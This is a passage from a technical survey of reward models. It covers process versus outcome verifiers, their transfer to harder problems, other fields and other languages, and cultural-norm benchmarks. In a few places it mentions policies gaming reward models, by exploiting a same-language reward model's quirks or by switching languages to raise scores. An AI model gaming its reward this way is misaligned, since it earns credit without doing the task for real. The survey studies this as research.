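The combined scores can serve for best-of-N selection or for weighted majority voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the largest total. Suppose a policy writes five solutions to one problem:

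| Solution | Answer | Step scores | Minimum | Last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 12 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 12 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 15 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| E | 15 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Plain majority voting picks 12, by three votes to two. If each vote is weighted by the solution's lowest step score, 12 gets 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.8 and 15 gets 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, so 15 wins. 12 wins by 2.3 to 1.5 if votes are weighted by the last step score, and by 1.9 to 1.5 if they are weighted by the average. All three solutions that end in 12 have a doubtful second step, and only weighting by the minimum makes that step count enough to change the result.

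If a model gives every solution the same score, weighted voting picks the same answer as plain voting. A useless model therefore does little harm, and the gain over plain voting measures how much information the scores add. Best-of-N lacks this protection because one overrated solution can decide the result.

### From school problems to olympiad problems

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, tested the step scores directly. They collected 3,400 solutions from twelve open language models, and people with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step in each or marked the whole solution as correct. The problems come from GSM8K (grade-school problems), MATH (competition problems), and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A model succeeds on a flawed solution only if it picks out the same first wrong step as the annotators. If a is its accuracy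 on flawed solutions and b its accuracy on correct ones, its score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A model that accepts every step has a = 0 and b = 100%, so its F1 is 0. The table shows F1 as a percentage.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
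| Qwen2.5 72B, prompted | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The first three are process reward models, and the last two are general language models prompted to find the first error. Some of the decline comes from the test. Flawed solutions average 5.3 steps in GSM8K and 8.6 in Omni-MATH, so the first error could be at more steps, and annotators disagreed more on the hard problems. But o1-mini lost only 11 points from the first column to the last, while Skywork-PRM lost 50.

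Skywork-PRM and the model trained on PRM800K both have Qwen2.5-Math backbones, so the backbone probably doesn't explain why the PRM800K model held up so much better. The main reason may be that PRM800K consists of solutions to MATH problems with step labels from people. The evaluation procedure also put Skywork-PRM at a disadvantage. Its scores need a cutoff below which a step counts as wrong, and Zheng and colleagues chose the cutoff that worked best on GSM8K. If the scores shift up or down on olympiad solutions, that cutoff will misclassify steps even where the model still scores correct steps above incorrect ones.

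Zheng and colleagues mainly blame automatic labels. To build Math-Shepherd, its developers had a language model continue each partial solution several times, and labelled each step by how often the continuations reached the correct final answer. These labels depend on which model writes the continuations and on the assumption that a wrong step leads to a wrong answer. That assumption is nearly true on easy problems, but on the hardest ones a correct answer is poor evidence that the steps are sound. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing a wrong step rose from 3.5% on GSM8K, the easiest set, to 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest.

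Step labels still matter in newer work. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares models on the same benchmark. A model trained on automatically inferred "pseudo-labels" had a very low F1. The strongest model overall was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an older model whose training included many step labels.

### Verifiers trained only on easier problems

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They trained reward models on levels 1 to 3 of the MATH dataset, which has five difficulty levels, and used them to weight votes on all five. Weighted voting beat plain voting, by a larger margin on levels 4 and 5 than on the easier levels. Their best system, with 34 billion parameters and 1,024 samples per problem, solved 52.5% of a 500-problem test set without any human labels for hard problems.

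This conflicts with ProcessBench less than it seems to. The "hard" problems in the easy-to-hard study by Sun, Yu and colleagues come from MATH, the second-easiest set in ProcessBench, where the model trained on PRM800K scored only 6 points lower than on GSM8K. The steep losses came on olympiad problems, which the study didn't include.

The studies also measured different things. Weighted voting only requires a model to score correct solutions somewhat higher on average than wrong ones, not to locate errors. Suppose 3 of 10 samples have the right answer and 4 share a wrong one, so plain voting fails. If the right solutions average 0.50 and those four average 0.35, weighted voting picks the right answer, with a total score of 1.50 against 1.40. A model could achieve that gap while often misidentifying the first wrong step. The gain may have been larger on hard problems because plain voting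 is usually right already on easy ones. The larger gain therefore doesn't mean that the scores were more accurate on hard problems.

The reinforcement learning results in the same study are weaker than its summary suggests. Before training, a seven-billion-parameter policy solved 12.2% of the hard problems (levels 4 and 5). It solved 14.9% after training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using process rewards and problems of every level. PPO with only the answer keys for easy problems reached 14.1%. The test set has about 260 hard problems, so the policy trained with the process reward model solved about two more of them. In a second set-up with different data, repeated rounds of direct preference optimization on all levels lowered accuracy on hard problems from 14.9% to 10.7%, while PPO raised it to 16.0%.

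Sun, Yu and colleagues also trained outcome reward models on introductory programming problems. With a 34-billion-parameter policy, using the reward model to pick the best of 16 programs solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 3.3% for a single sample. On competition problems, it solved 3 of 100, while a single sample solved none. As in the difficulty shifts of GENIES, training on easy examples helped on harder ones but was far from sufficient.

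### From mathematics to chemistry and law

Zeng and colleagues tested process reward models on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 fields. They took about 150 questions per field and had an eight-billion-parameter Llama model write the solutions. The table compares plain voting over 16 solutions with voting that weights each solution by its lowest step score, using two reward models trained on mathematics.

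| Field | Plain voting | Gain with Math-Shepherd | Gain with Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53% | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67% | +1.46 | +2.00 |
| Biology | 75.38% | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Law | 35.93% | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| Philosophy | 44.83% | −0.13 | +0.34 |

A gain of 4.80 points is about seven questions out of 150, and 0.35 points is about half a question, so small differences between fields mean little. The broad pattern of small gains outside mathematics is clearer, with Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM gaining only 0.71 points on average. The mathematics-trained models did worse with best-of-N, failing to beat plain voting in any group of fields except mathematics.

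The kinds of mistake in the solutions explain part of this pattern. For *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people mark and classify the first error in solutions to science and logic problems. Miscalculations made up 47% of the errors in chemistry but only 5% in biology, while errors of outside knowledge made up 13% in chemistry and 44% in biology. Mathematical training data include many miscalculations but no factual errors about topics such as enzymes.

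However, missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. In the logic problems of *LSR-Ben*, over 80% of the errors were faulty inferences and almost none required outside knowledge, yet process reward models were still much worse at finding errors there than in mathematics. These models tended to miss errors, while general language models tended to report too many. Mathematics training apparently teaches a model to recognize bad inferences mainly when they look mathematical.

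### Synthetic step labels for many fields

To train a process reward model for all 14 fields, Zeng and colleagues generated their own data. The eight-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each of 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model, prompted with the correct answer and definitions of good and bad steps, then looked for the first bad step in each solution. The researchers labelled the steps before it as correct and discarded everything after it. This gave 84,098 solutions, 47,163 of which had a bad step.

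The researchers checked 90 of the labelled solutions by hand. They agreed with 83% of the labels on solutions marked fully correct and 70% on those marked flawed, and estimate from this that about 75% of the dataset is labelled correctly. With so few checks, the true figure could easily be nine points higher or lower. When they removed the correct answer and the definitions from the labelling model's prompt, agreement on solutions marked fully correct fell to 7%. The model therefore depended heavily on this information, and the method won't work on questions with no known answer.

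VersaPRM started from a Llama model that the researchers had already trained on PRM800K. In law, voting with VersaPRM was 7.9 points more accurate than plain voting, while voting with Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM was 1.3 points more accurate. (The gain of 0.35 above is for 16 samples.) The law samples therefore included correct answers that the mathematics-trained model failed to pick out.

VersaPRM's training and test questions came from the same dataset, so some of its gain could come from familiarity with the format. Zeng and colleagues tested this by training one model on only the mathematics questions and another on a random sample of the same size from all fields. The second model did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it, so the variety of fields helped in addition to any familiarity with the format. A version of VersaPRM built on a Qwen model specialized in mathematics did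 worse than the Llama version, which the researchers attribute to the Qwen model's weaker general knowledge.

### From mathematics to code

Code appears to be an exception to the poor transfer. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one process reward model on mathematics and another on code, both from Qwen2.5-72B, and used each to pick the best of eight programs. The results below are for programs written by a seven-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

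| Selection | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 81.1% | 72.2% | 14.2% | 49.0% |
| Majority vote | 81.5% | 73.7% | 15.6% | 50.7% |
| Mathematics-trained | 86.0% | 77.3% | 22.6% | 54.2% |
| Code-trained | 84.2% | 78.6% | 18.7% | 52.3% |

Across three policies and four benchmarks, the mathematics-trained model did better in eight comparisons, the code-trained model in two, and they tied in two. The mathematics data included human step labels and had been filtered to keep only steps on which several language models agreed, while a language model had labelled the code data. Better labels may have made up for the less relevant subject, so these results don't show that mathematics is the better training subject for judging code.

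Unlike legal problems, programming contest problems and mathematics problems usually state everything needed to solve them, and their solutions are chains of exact deductions. The mathematics-trained outcome models in *Themis* similarly did well on code that resembled mathematics and badly on real commits.

Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on patterns of activity inside a language model. By their measure, mathematics and code responses were more alike when the reward models had selected them (30.95) than when they had not (26.75). In one example, passages that reconsidered an earlier step got high scores. Reconsidering a step could be a useful sign of care or a shortcut that works in both fields, and the measure can't distinguish the two.

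Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found less reliable transfer. They compared outcome reward models with process reward models whose step labels covered only mathematics. The process models were consistently better at picking solutions on MATH. On LiveCodeBench, the 9-billion-parameter process model beat its outcome counterpart but the 32-billion one didn't, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the order was reversed.

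Process reward models and general reward models can both score low on GPQA. *GPRM* (2026) reports that a small process reward model had an accuracy of 71% on MATH and 58% on GPQA, while Athene-RM-70B, a general reward model, scored 79% and 59%.

### Four types of verifier in 14 fields

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, asked whether step scores are worth using outside mathematics. They trained scalar and generative versions of both outcome and process reward models on the same backbones. The scalar process model takes the minimum of its step scores. The generative outcome model writes several checks of the whole solution, and its score is the average probability of "yes" across them. The generative process model judges each step in turn, stops at the first error, and then gives an overall verdict.

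In mathematics, as in earlier work, the scalar process model beat the scalar outcome model, and the generative models beat both. On the 14 fields of MMLU-Pro, the scalar process model no longer beat the scalar outcome model, and the generative process model did worse than the others. The generative outcome model did best overall, and this held across solutions from five policies and across three backbones. It also did best on GPQA, and it beat or roughly matched the generative process model on medical and legal exams.

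The generative outcome model took about 0.057 seconds per solution, over a hundred times as long as either scalar model. But it depended less on varied training data. When Lee and colleagues trained each model on a single field, both scalar types became much worse, while the generative types became only slightly worse.

The mathematics models learned from human step labels, while the models for other fields learned from VersaPRM's automatic labels, so the comparison varies the source of the labels as well as the subject. Step scoring might therefore keep its advantage in law or medicine if experts labelled the steps, but nobody in this comparison tried that.

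### Long solutions and noisy labels

Every additional step gives a process reward model another chance to reject a correct solution. Suppose the model wrongly rejects each correct step with an independent probability of 3%, and a solution passes only if every step does. A correct 5-step solution then passes with probability 0.97^5, or 86%, and a correct 30-step solution with probability 0.97^30, or 40%.

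Wrong solutions also pass less often as they get longer. If the model catches 70% of real errors, a 5-step solution with one error passes with probability 0.3 × 0.97^4, or 27%, and a 30-step one with probability 0.3 × 0.97^29, or 12%. At either length, a correct solution is still about three times as likely to pass as a wrong one. But when the policy's solutions differ in length, a wrong solution can be more likely to pass than a correct one. A correct solution of 45 steps passes only 25% of the time, less often than the wrong one of 5 steps. A fixed cutoff also rejects a larger share of correct solutions as length increases.

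In a related result, Lee and colleagues prove that if each step adds some independent error, the expected squared error of a process model's log score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. For outcome models the error stays below a fixed bound, but the proof relies on an assumption about the variance of their errors, so the experiments matter more. In them, both process models became considerably worse than the outcome models at judging long solutions.

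The evidence across fields is weaker. The correlation between a field's average solution length and the gain over plain voting was −0.61 for the generative process model, but close to zero (−0.06) for the scalar process model. The outcome models had positive correlations of 0.32 and 0.40, but with only 14 fields, these could also be due to chance.

Label noise seems to matter more for the scalar process model than for the generative one. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K, the scalar model's accuracy fell sharply, while the generative model was fairly robust. The generative model was trained on checks written by another language model, and the researchers kept a check only if its verdicts matched the step labels up to the first error. If each verdict matches 95% of the time, 77% of checks on 5-step solutions survive but only 36% of those on 20-step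 solutions. The filter therefore removed mostly long solutions, and the model learned from shorter solutions than it later had to judge. Lee and colleagues tried a looser filter and better labels, but neither restored many of the long solutions or improved the results, so they couldn't confirm that the missing solutions caused the generative model's poor performance.

### Solutions that recover from a mistake

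A solution may contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. For example, it may state that 7 × 8 is 54 and correct this to 56 two lines later. If the wrong line scores 0.1 and the solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, the solution can't score above 0.1. The training data reinforce this penalty, because developers usually cut a solution off at its first error or treat everything after it as wrong.

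Lee and colleagues tested reward models on the ProcessBench solutions that have a wrong step but a correct final answer, which make up 15.3% of the benchmark. Process models did especially badly on them, and larger ones did worse than smaller ones. Outcome models did better. Their accuracy fell when the researchers replaced the earlier steps with steps from other solutions, so they weren't just recognizing the final answers.

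Zheng and colleagues cite these same solutions as evidence of unsound reasoning, and ProcessBench rewards process models for rejecting them. Some may contain mistakes that are never corrected, and may reach the right answer by luck or because two mistakes cancel out. Rejecting such solutions lowers accuracy when a developer only needs the right option on a multiple-choice exam, but it is appropriate when the developer needs a valid proof, since a wrong step invalidates a proof even if its conclusion is true.

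## English-trained reward models used in other languages

Few languages have large preference datasets, so the cheapest way to train a policy in Turkish or Vietnamese is to reuse a reward model trained in another language. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reuse Your Rewards*. They trained a reward model in each of several languages, used each to improve policies in the others, and had people and language models judge the results.

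A reward model trained on English can fail in three ways when it scores text in another language. Suppose a Korean user wants help writing an apology to an employer. The model may misinterpret the Korean. It may interpret the text correctly but fail to score the better draft higher, because its preference for clear answers depended on English wording. Or it may apply its English standard correctly and still favor the wrong draft, because Korean verb endings mark respect and the English standard ignores them. Only judgments from Korean speakers could supply a standard that covers these endings.

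### Borrowed reward models in six languages

For summarization, Wu and colleagues had human ratings of summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. For dialogue, they had ranked conversations in English, Spanish and Russian. They used best-of-N selection for both tasks. They used reinforcement learning only for summarization because it didn't work on the dialogue data. The judges compared each response with one from the same policy without the reward model's influence, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

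Reward models trained in another language generally helped. In the best cases, people preferred the improved policy's responses more than 70% of the time. The two language models used as judges, GPT-4 and PaLM-2-L, agreed with people on 62% to 69% of the summaries, about as often as people agree with each other.

Sometimes a reward model trained in another language outperformed one trained in the target language. People judged only 100 or 250 responses per language pair, giving margins of error of about 10 and 6 percentage points respectively, so their votes alone can't establish a small advantage. Judgments by GPT-4 and PaLM-2-L are stronger evidence because they showed the same pattern across more language pairs.

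Wu and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a reward model's quirks more easily when the reward model was trained in the policy's language. For example, a Turkish policy can learn to use Turkish words that a Turkish reward model happens to overrate. The words an English reward model overrates are mostly English, so the Turkish policy doesn't write them.

The evidence for this is thin. A formula based only on which words a summary contains explained 65% of the variation in reward models' scores in their own language and 63% in another. Borrowed reward models won less often under judges trained on native data, as the theory predicts, but such judges would favour native choices anyway. New reward models trained on source ratings translated into the target language had an average win rate of 57.5%, compared with 58.8% for reward models borrowed directly, but translation errors could explain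 the difference.

Better source data might be a simpler explanation. The ranking of source languages was much the same for every target language, and English was usually near the top. If the English ratings were made more carefully, an English reward model could beat a Turkish one in Turkish because it had learned a better standard. Wu and colleagues mention annotator quality as a possible cause but didn't test it. The ranking didn't match the amount of rating data or the languages' shares of the pretraining text. None of 123 grammatical and phonological features predicted which pairs of languages would work well together, though six languages are too few to rule out such an effect.

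A reward model's accuracy on held-out ratings also did not reliably predict its usefulness. When source languages were ranked by the accuracy of their reward models and by their usefulness, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.1. The Vietnamese reward model was about as accurate in Vietnamese as a baseline that always gives the most common rating, yet it improved policies in other languages.

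To succeed in these experiments, a reward model must both read the other language and apply the same standard in it. The experiments provide little evidence about standards that differ between cultures, since a good summary is good for much the same reasons in any language. Wu and colleagues expect transfer to be worse on culture-specific tasks, and possibly from languages with less pretraining text than the six they studied.

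### Why English may be a good source

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a reward model for each of the five languages on each of two three-billion-parameter backbones, then tested the models on translations of RewardBench. The table shows the results for the Llama backbone, with the English-trained model's advantage in points on two of RewardBench's four sections.

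| Test language | Trained on that language | Trained on English | Advantage on Chat | Advantage on Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | +7.2 | +6.9 |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | +7.6 | +9.4 |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | +0.2 | +12.9 |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | −14.0 | +26.7 |

English-trained models also scored higher on average with the Qwen backbone, by 2.6 to 4.3 points. But in Korean and Chinese, most of the advantage comes from the Reasoning section (mathematics and code). Without that section, the English-trained Llama model leads by only 1.4 points in Korean and trails by 2.8 in Chinese. On Chinese chat it was right only 54.7% of the time, barely better than guessing.

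Another limitation is that the English reward models were trained on the original pairs, while the others were trained on machine translations, which can easily garble a derivation or a comment in a program. The results show that translating English preference data may not be worth the effort, but they don't show that English pairs are better than pairs written and judged by Korean speakers.

Hong and colleagues offer an explanation based on the reward models' hidden vectors. They gave each reward model the same passage in five languages, stacked the five hidden vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values σ1 to σ5, which measure how far the vectors spread in different directions. They then took the share of the largest:

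f = σ1 / (σ1 + σ2 + σ3 + σ4 + σ5).

With two languages and vectors of length 1, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c), where c is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. If the vectors are perpendicular, c is 0 and f is 0.5. If c is 0.8, the singular values are about 1.34 and 0.45, so f is 0.75. If the vectors are identical, f is 1.

English training kept f closest to its value in the original language model, while Korean training raised it most. Hong and colleagues conclude that English training helps the reward model generalize by preserving distinctions the backbone learned in pretraining. They add that token vectors in the Llama and Qwen backbones have similar lengths across languages, unlike those in two models pretrained mainly on English. This suggests that Llama and Qwen already handle the other languages well.

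The measure is ambiguous, however, because a model that gives five translations of a passage nearly the same vector may have lost information or may have learned to represent meaning independently of language. Under the inner-product account of Razin and colleagues, language-independent representations would help a preference carry over between languages. Distinguishing the two explanations would require checking whether different passages also become harder to tell apart. English training may also change the backbone least simply because the original English pairs resemble its earlier training data more than machine translations do.

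The reward models' labels were useful for training policies. Hong and colleagues had a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model write four responses to each of 10,000 translated prompts. They paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization. With labels from the English reward model, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose most in Spanish, by 9.3 points. These labels worked better than those from the target-language reward models in three of the four languages and equally well in Chinese. A language model judged the responses, so the gains may partly reflect its preferences.

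English may not be the best source language for every kind of training. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) studied policies rather than reward models. It found that reinforcement learning on Bengali data transferred best to Chinese in two Qwen3 models, and that Swahili and Telugu gained more from data in their own language than better-resourced languages did from theirs.

### The gap from English on M-RewardBench

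Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-RewardBench*, measured how much accuracy reward models lose outside English. They used Google Translate to translate 2,869 pairs from the original RewardBench into 22 other languages and tested more than twenty models. Generative reward models lost 3 points on average compared with English, while scalar and implicit ones lost more than 8. The largest loss was 6 points for a generative model and more than 13 for a scalar or implicit one.

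| Model | Spanish | Chinese | Hindi | Hebrew | Persian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 84.7% | 83.1% | 83.2% | 82.4% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 66.0% | 62.7% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 60.4% |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B, scalar | 79.8% | 79.0% | 72.9% | 64.0% | 74.2% |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, scalar | 74.8% | 65.7% | 56.3% | 57.2% | 57.7% |

Comparing the two Llama rows helps separate the ability to read a language from the transfer of a learned standard for judging responses. As a prompted judge, Llama 3.1 8B is almost as accurate in Hebrew as in Spanish, so it apparently reads Hebrew well enough for this task. The scalar reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B is 14 points more accurate than the prompted judge in Spanish and Persian but no more accurate in Hebrew, so the gain from reward training didn't carry over to Hebrew. The comparison is rough, because the prompted judge sees both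 responses at once and may have weaknesses that hide differences between languages.

The losses also depended on the task. The ten best models lost about 6 points on each of Chat, Chat Hard and Safety but only about 2 on Reasoning, where equations and program code look much the same in every language. On Chat, the scalar and implicit models accounted for most of the losses. URM lost 20.8 points, while GPT-4 Turbo lost 1.6.

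Averaged over all the models, accuracy was highest in Portuguese, at 70.5%, and lowest in Persian, at 64.1%, with Hebrew only slightly higher. Gureja and colleagues name Arabic as the lowest, which doesn't match their full table. They report higher scores for languages with more data, for the Indo-European and Sino-Tibetan families, and for the Latin and Cyrillic scripts. These traits overlap, but the Tulu model scored below 58% in Persian, Hindi and Greek, which are all Indo-European, so language family explains the differences less well than script or the amount of training text.

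Some of the gap comes from the translations. When the researchers replaced Google Translate with a weaker system, NLLB, scores fell by another 1 to 3 points. Native speakers checked samples in Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish and agreed with 80% to 87% of the original labels. After the researchers removed bad items and settled disputed labels with the annotators, agreement rose to between 94% and 98%. Wrong labels can therefore explain only a few points of the remaining gap, at least in those languages.

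### What a translated test leaves out

To make RewardBench translatable, Gureja and colleagues removed questions that depend on English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". This makes the comparison between languages fairer, but it leaves mainly questions whose right answer is the same everywhere. Translation can also preserve an answer that is wrong for the new audience. A question about which number to call in an emergency would still have 911 as its correct answer in Japanese, although the number for an ambulance in Japan is 119. A literal translation of an idiom may be understandable but sound foreign, and if both responses have this fault, the test can't measure whether a reward model detects it.

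*MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark covering 18 languages, including Swahili, Basque and Galician, that was built without translating whole preference datasets. Native speakers compiled questions for each language about rhymes, homophones and alphabetical order. The benchmark also tests whether a model rejects responses with inserted words from another language. The twelve models tested averaged 68.9%.

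An eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model had the highest overall score, 76.2%, compared with 74.6% for GPT-4. GPT-4 did worse mainly on safety, where it often chose a harmful answer over a refusal. It scored 14 points higher than the Skywork model on the language questions and 9 points higher on both mathematics and chat. A single multilingual average can hide which ability a model lacks, so the Skywork model's higher overall score doesn't mean that it understood the languages better.

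Pairwise accuracy can also hide a shift in overall score levels. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck et al., 2026) compared scores for the same content in the 23 languages of M-RewardBench. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores. Across four scalar reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web text and its average score was −0.81.

A Skywork reward model ranked pairs of responses correctly 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but with a single score cutoff for all languages, it accepted 23% of English responses and 67% of Ukrainian ones. One response that accepted the premise of a loaded question about free speech scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. The model ranked it below the better response in both languages, but only the English version fell below the cutoff. In reinforcement learning, a policy might raise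 its reward just by switching languages.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that reward models give unfamiliar text higher scores because they are less certain about it. Languages that were harder for the backbones to predict did get higher scores, but within a single language, harder-to-predict responses often got lower ones, so uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. Differences in translation quality may also have contributed, since Zhou and colleagues say human professionals did the translations, whereas Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate. Subtracting a separate constant for each language reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 61% on average. This correction requires identifying the language first, and a standard tool classified 44% of Hindi prompts with an English wrapper as English.

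### Training on 72 languages

Newer reward models have narrowed the gap on the translated test. According to *CroCo* (2026), Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B beats all the models that Gureja and colleagues tested. In *MR3* (2025), Anugraha, Hung and colleagues trained generative reward models on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. The models learned from reasoning and verdicts written by a larger language model, GPT-OSS-120B. The table shows accuracy for three versions of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

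| Model | RewardBench, English | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, prompted | 89.7% | 88.5% | 84.3% |
| R3, trained on English only | 91.0% | 88.1% | 84.0% |
| mR3, trained on 72 languages | 90.8% | 89.2% | 86.1% |

English-only training improved accuracy in English but not in other languages, so the gap between them grew from 1.3 to 2.9 points. Multilingual training raised accuracy in both English and the other languages and left a gap of 1.6 points. The English-only model also used fewer examples, so language coverage alone may not explain the difference. The gain is much smaller than the losses Gureja and colleagues found in 2024, because the prompted Qwen3 model already did well on this test.

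A generative reward model can reason in one language about text in another. Anugraha and colleagues compared three set-ups: English instructions with English reasoning, translated instructions with English reasoning, and instructions and reasoning both in the language of the text. They kept only training examples that GPT-OSS-120B had judged correctly under all three, so that the models learned from the same questions. Using English for both instructions and reasoning was the most accurate, and translated instructions with English reasoning came close. Reasoning in the text's own language was the least accurate at first but improved the most with training, after which it beat the original Qwen3 models working entirely in English.

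The result suggests that these models can often read a language better than they can reason in it. Reasoning in English may therefore be more accurate, but a user who wants to check the verdict may need an explanation in their own language. Twenty native speakers of 12 languages rated explanations in their language on a scale from 1 to 3. The 14-billion-parameter mR3 model scored 2.78 for factual correctness and 2.67 for logic, compared with 2.06 and 2.05 for the original Qwen3.

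The raters also often preferred mR3's explanations in languages that have very little text and were absent from its reward training. This suggests that the format and habits of good reasoning carry over to these languages, but the ratings measure the quality of the explanations, not how often the verdicts match local preferences. These languages may still have appeared in the backbone's pretraining.

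Evidence on languages with little text remains sparse. *Lost in Translation* (2026) notes that none of the languages in M-RewardBench is low-resource. Son and colleagues tested such languages and found clearly lower accuracy on language questions and safety. In a separate test on reading exercises in 122 languages, the models tended to score good responses lower and bad ones higher when the language had less text. This narrows the gap between good and bad responses, which is worse than a uniform shift in scores because a uniform shift would not affect pairwise accuracy.

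### Local tone, facts and norms

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring what native speakers want. Its prompts still began as English templates, but native speakers in the relevant regions translated them and added local details, such as a holiday or the customs of a family meal. The dataset covers 47 language varieties, including several kinds of English and Spanish. At least three annotators rated each response for fluency, tone, fit with local usage or local factual accuracy.

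General language models without special training did poorly as judges. The best of the eight correctly predicted which response people had rated higher, or that the two had tied, 59% of the time. Scoring both responses together worked much better than scoring them separately, which gave at most 46%. After training on the human ratings, a Llama 4 model agreed with people about as much as people agreed with each other. The model could therefore learn the task, but the experiment doesn't show whether it improved by reading the responses better or by learning local standards.

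Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a small Qwen judge and used it as the reward model for a policy. The policy improved in both human and language-model ratings, but the gain was 0.6 points larger in the language-model ratings. Evaluating a multilingual policy only with other language models can therefore overstate how native its output is.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested cultural knowledge and values more directly in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. Their benchmark, CARB, covers ten cultures and, like RewardBench 2, has four responses per prompt. They produced the wrong responses by giving language models reference material that didn't match the prompt. The best model, Qwen3-235B, scored 76.5%, and questions about values were the hardest.

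CARB also shows that a translated general test can poorly predict performance on cultural tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with each of 17 reward models and tested the policies on cultural tasks. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, while scores on M-RewardBench, a translated general test, explained less than 10%. In a smaller test, the weaker reward models' scores changed more when the researchers rephrased or translated a response than when they altered the cultural fact in it. CARB is also partly translated, since its questions on values come from English survey questions.

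*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) isolated how reward models apply cultural standards by giving them social situations that never state the relevant norm. It didn't compare languages. The table shows scores on two benchmarks when each reward model chooses from 16 responses. Higher scores mean more appropriate behaviour.

| Selection method | NormCompass, out of 5 | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|
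| Random choice | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 3.69 | 55.6 |
| INF-ORM Llama 70B | 3.83 | 55.4 |
| CRISP 0.6B, trained on cultural norms | 3.87 | 58.9 |
| CRISP 4B, trained on cultural norms | 3.92 | 60.2 |

All seven general reward models did worse than random choice on CultureForest. The cultural models have an advantage on NormCompass because the automatic evaluator that grades it also supplied their training labels. Their lead on CultureForest, which has its own grading procedure, is better evidence that they learned something about norms.

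The differences were much larger in reinforcement learning. When Yuan and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with a general Skywork reward model, its NormCompass score rose from 3.27 to 3.52, but its CultureForest score fell from 56.2 to 24.0. With the cultural reward model, the scores rose to 3.69 and 57.6. The CultureForest drop is probably too steep to be explained by poor knowledge of local norms alone. The policy may also have adopted a style or format that CultureForest penalizes.

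## Harmlessness judgments on new harms and borderline requests

Norms also determine which requests a language model should refuse. A reward model learns this from preference pairs in which the better response is a refusal or a safe answer and the worse one is harmful. Developers often mix these pairs with helpfulness data, where the better response usually does more of what the user asked. The reward model therefore has to learn two opposite preferences and which requests each applies to.

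### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward model

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately at Anthropic. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a language model for help and chose the better of two responses. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful of the two, which became the rejected response. The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

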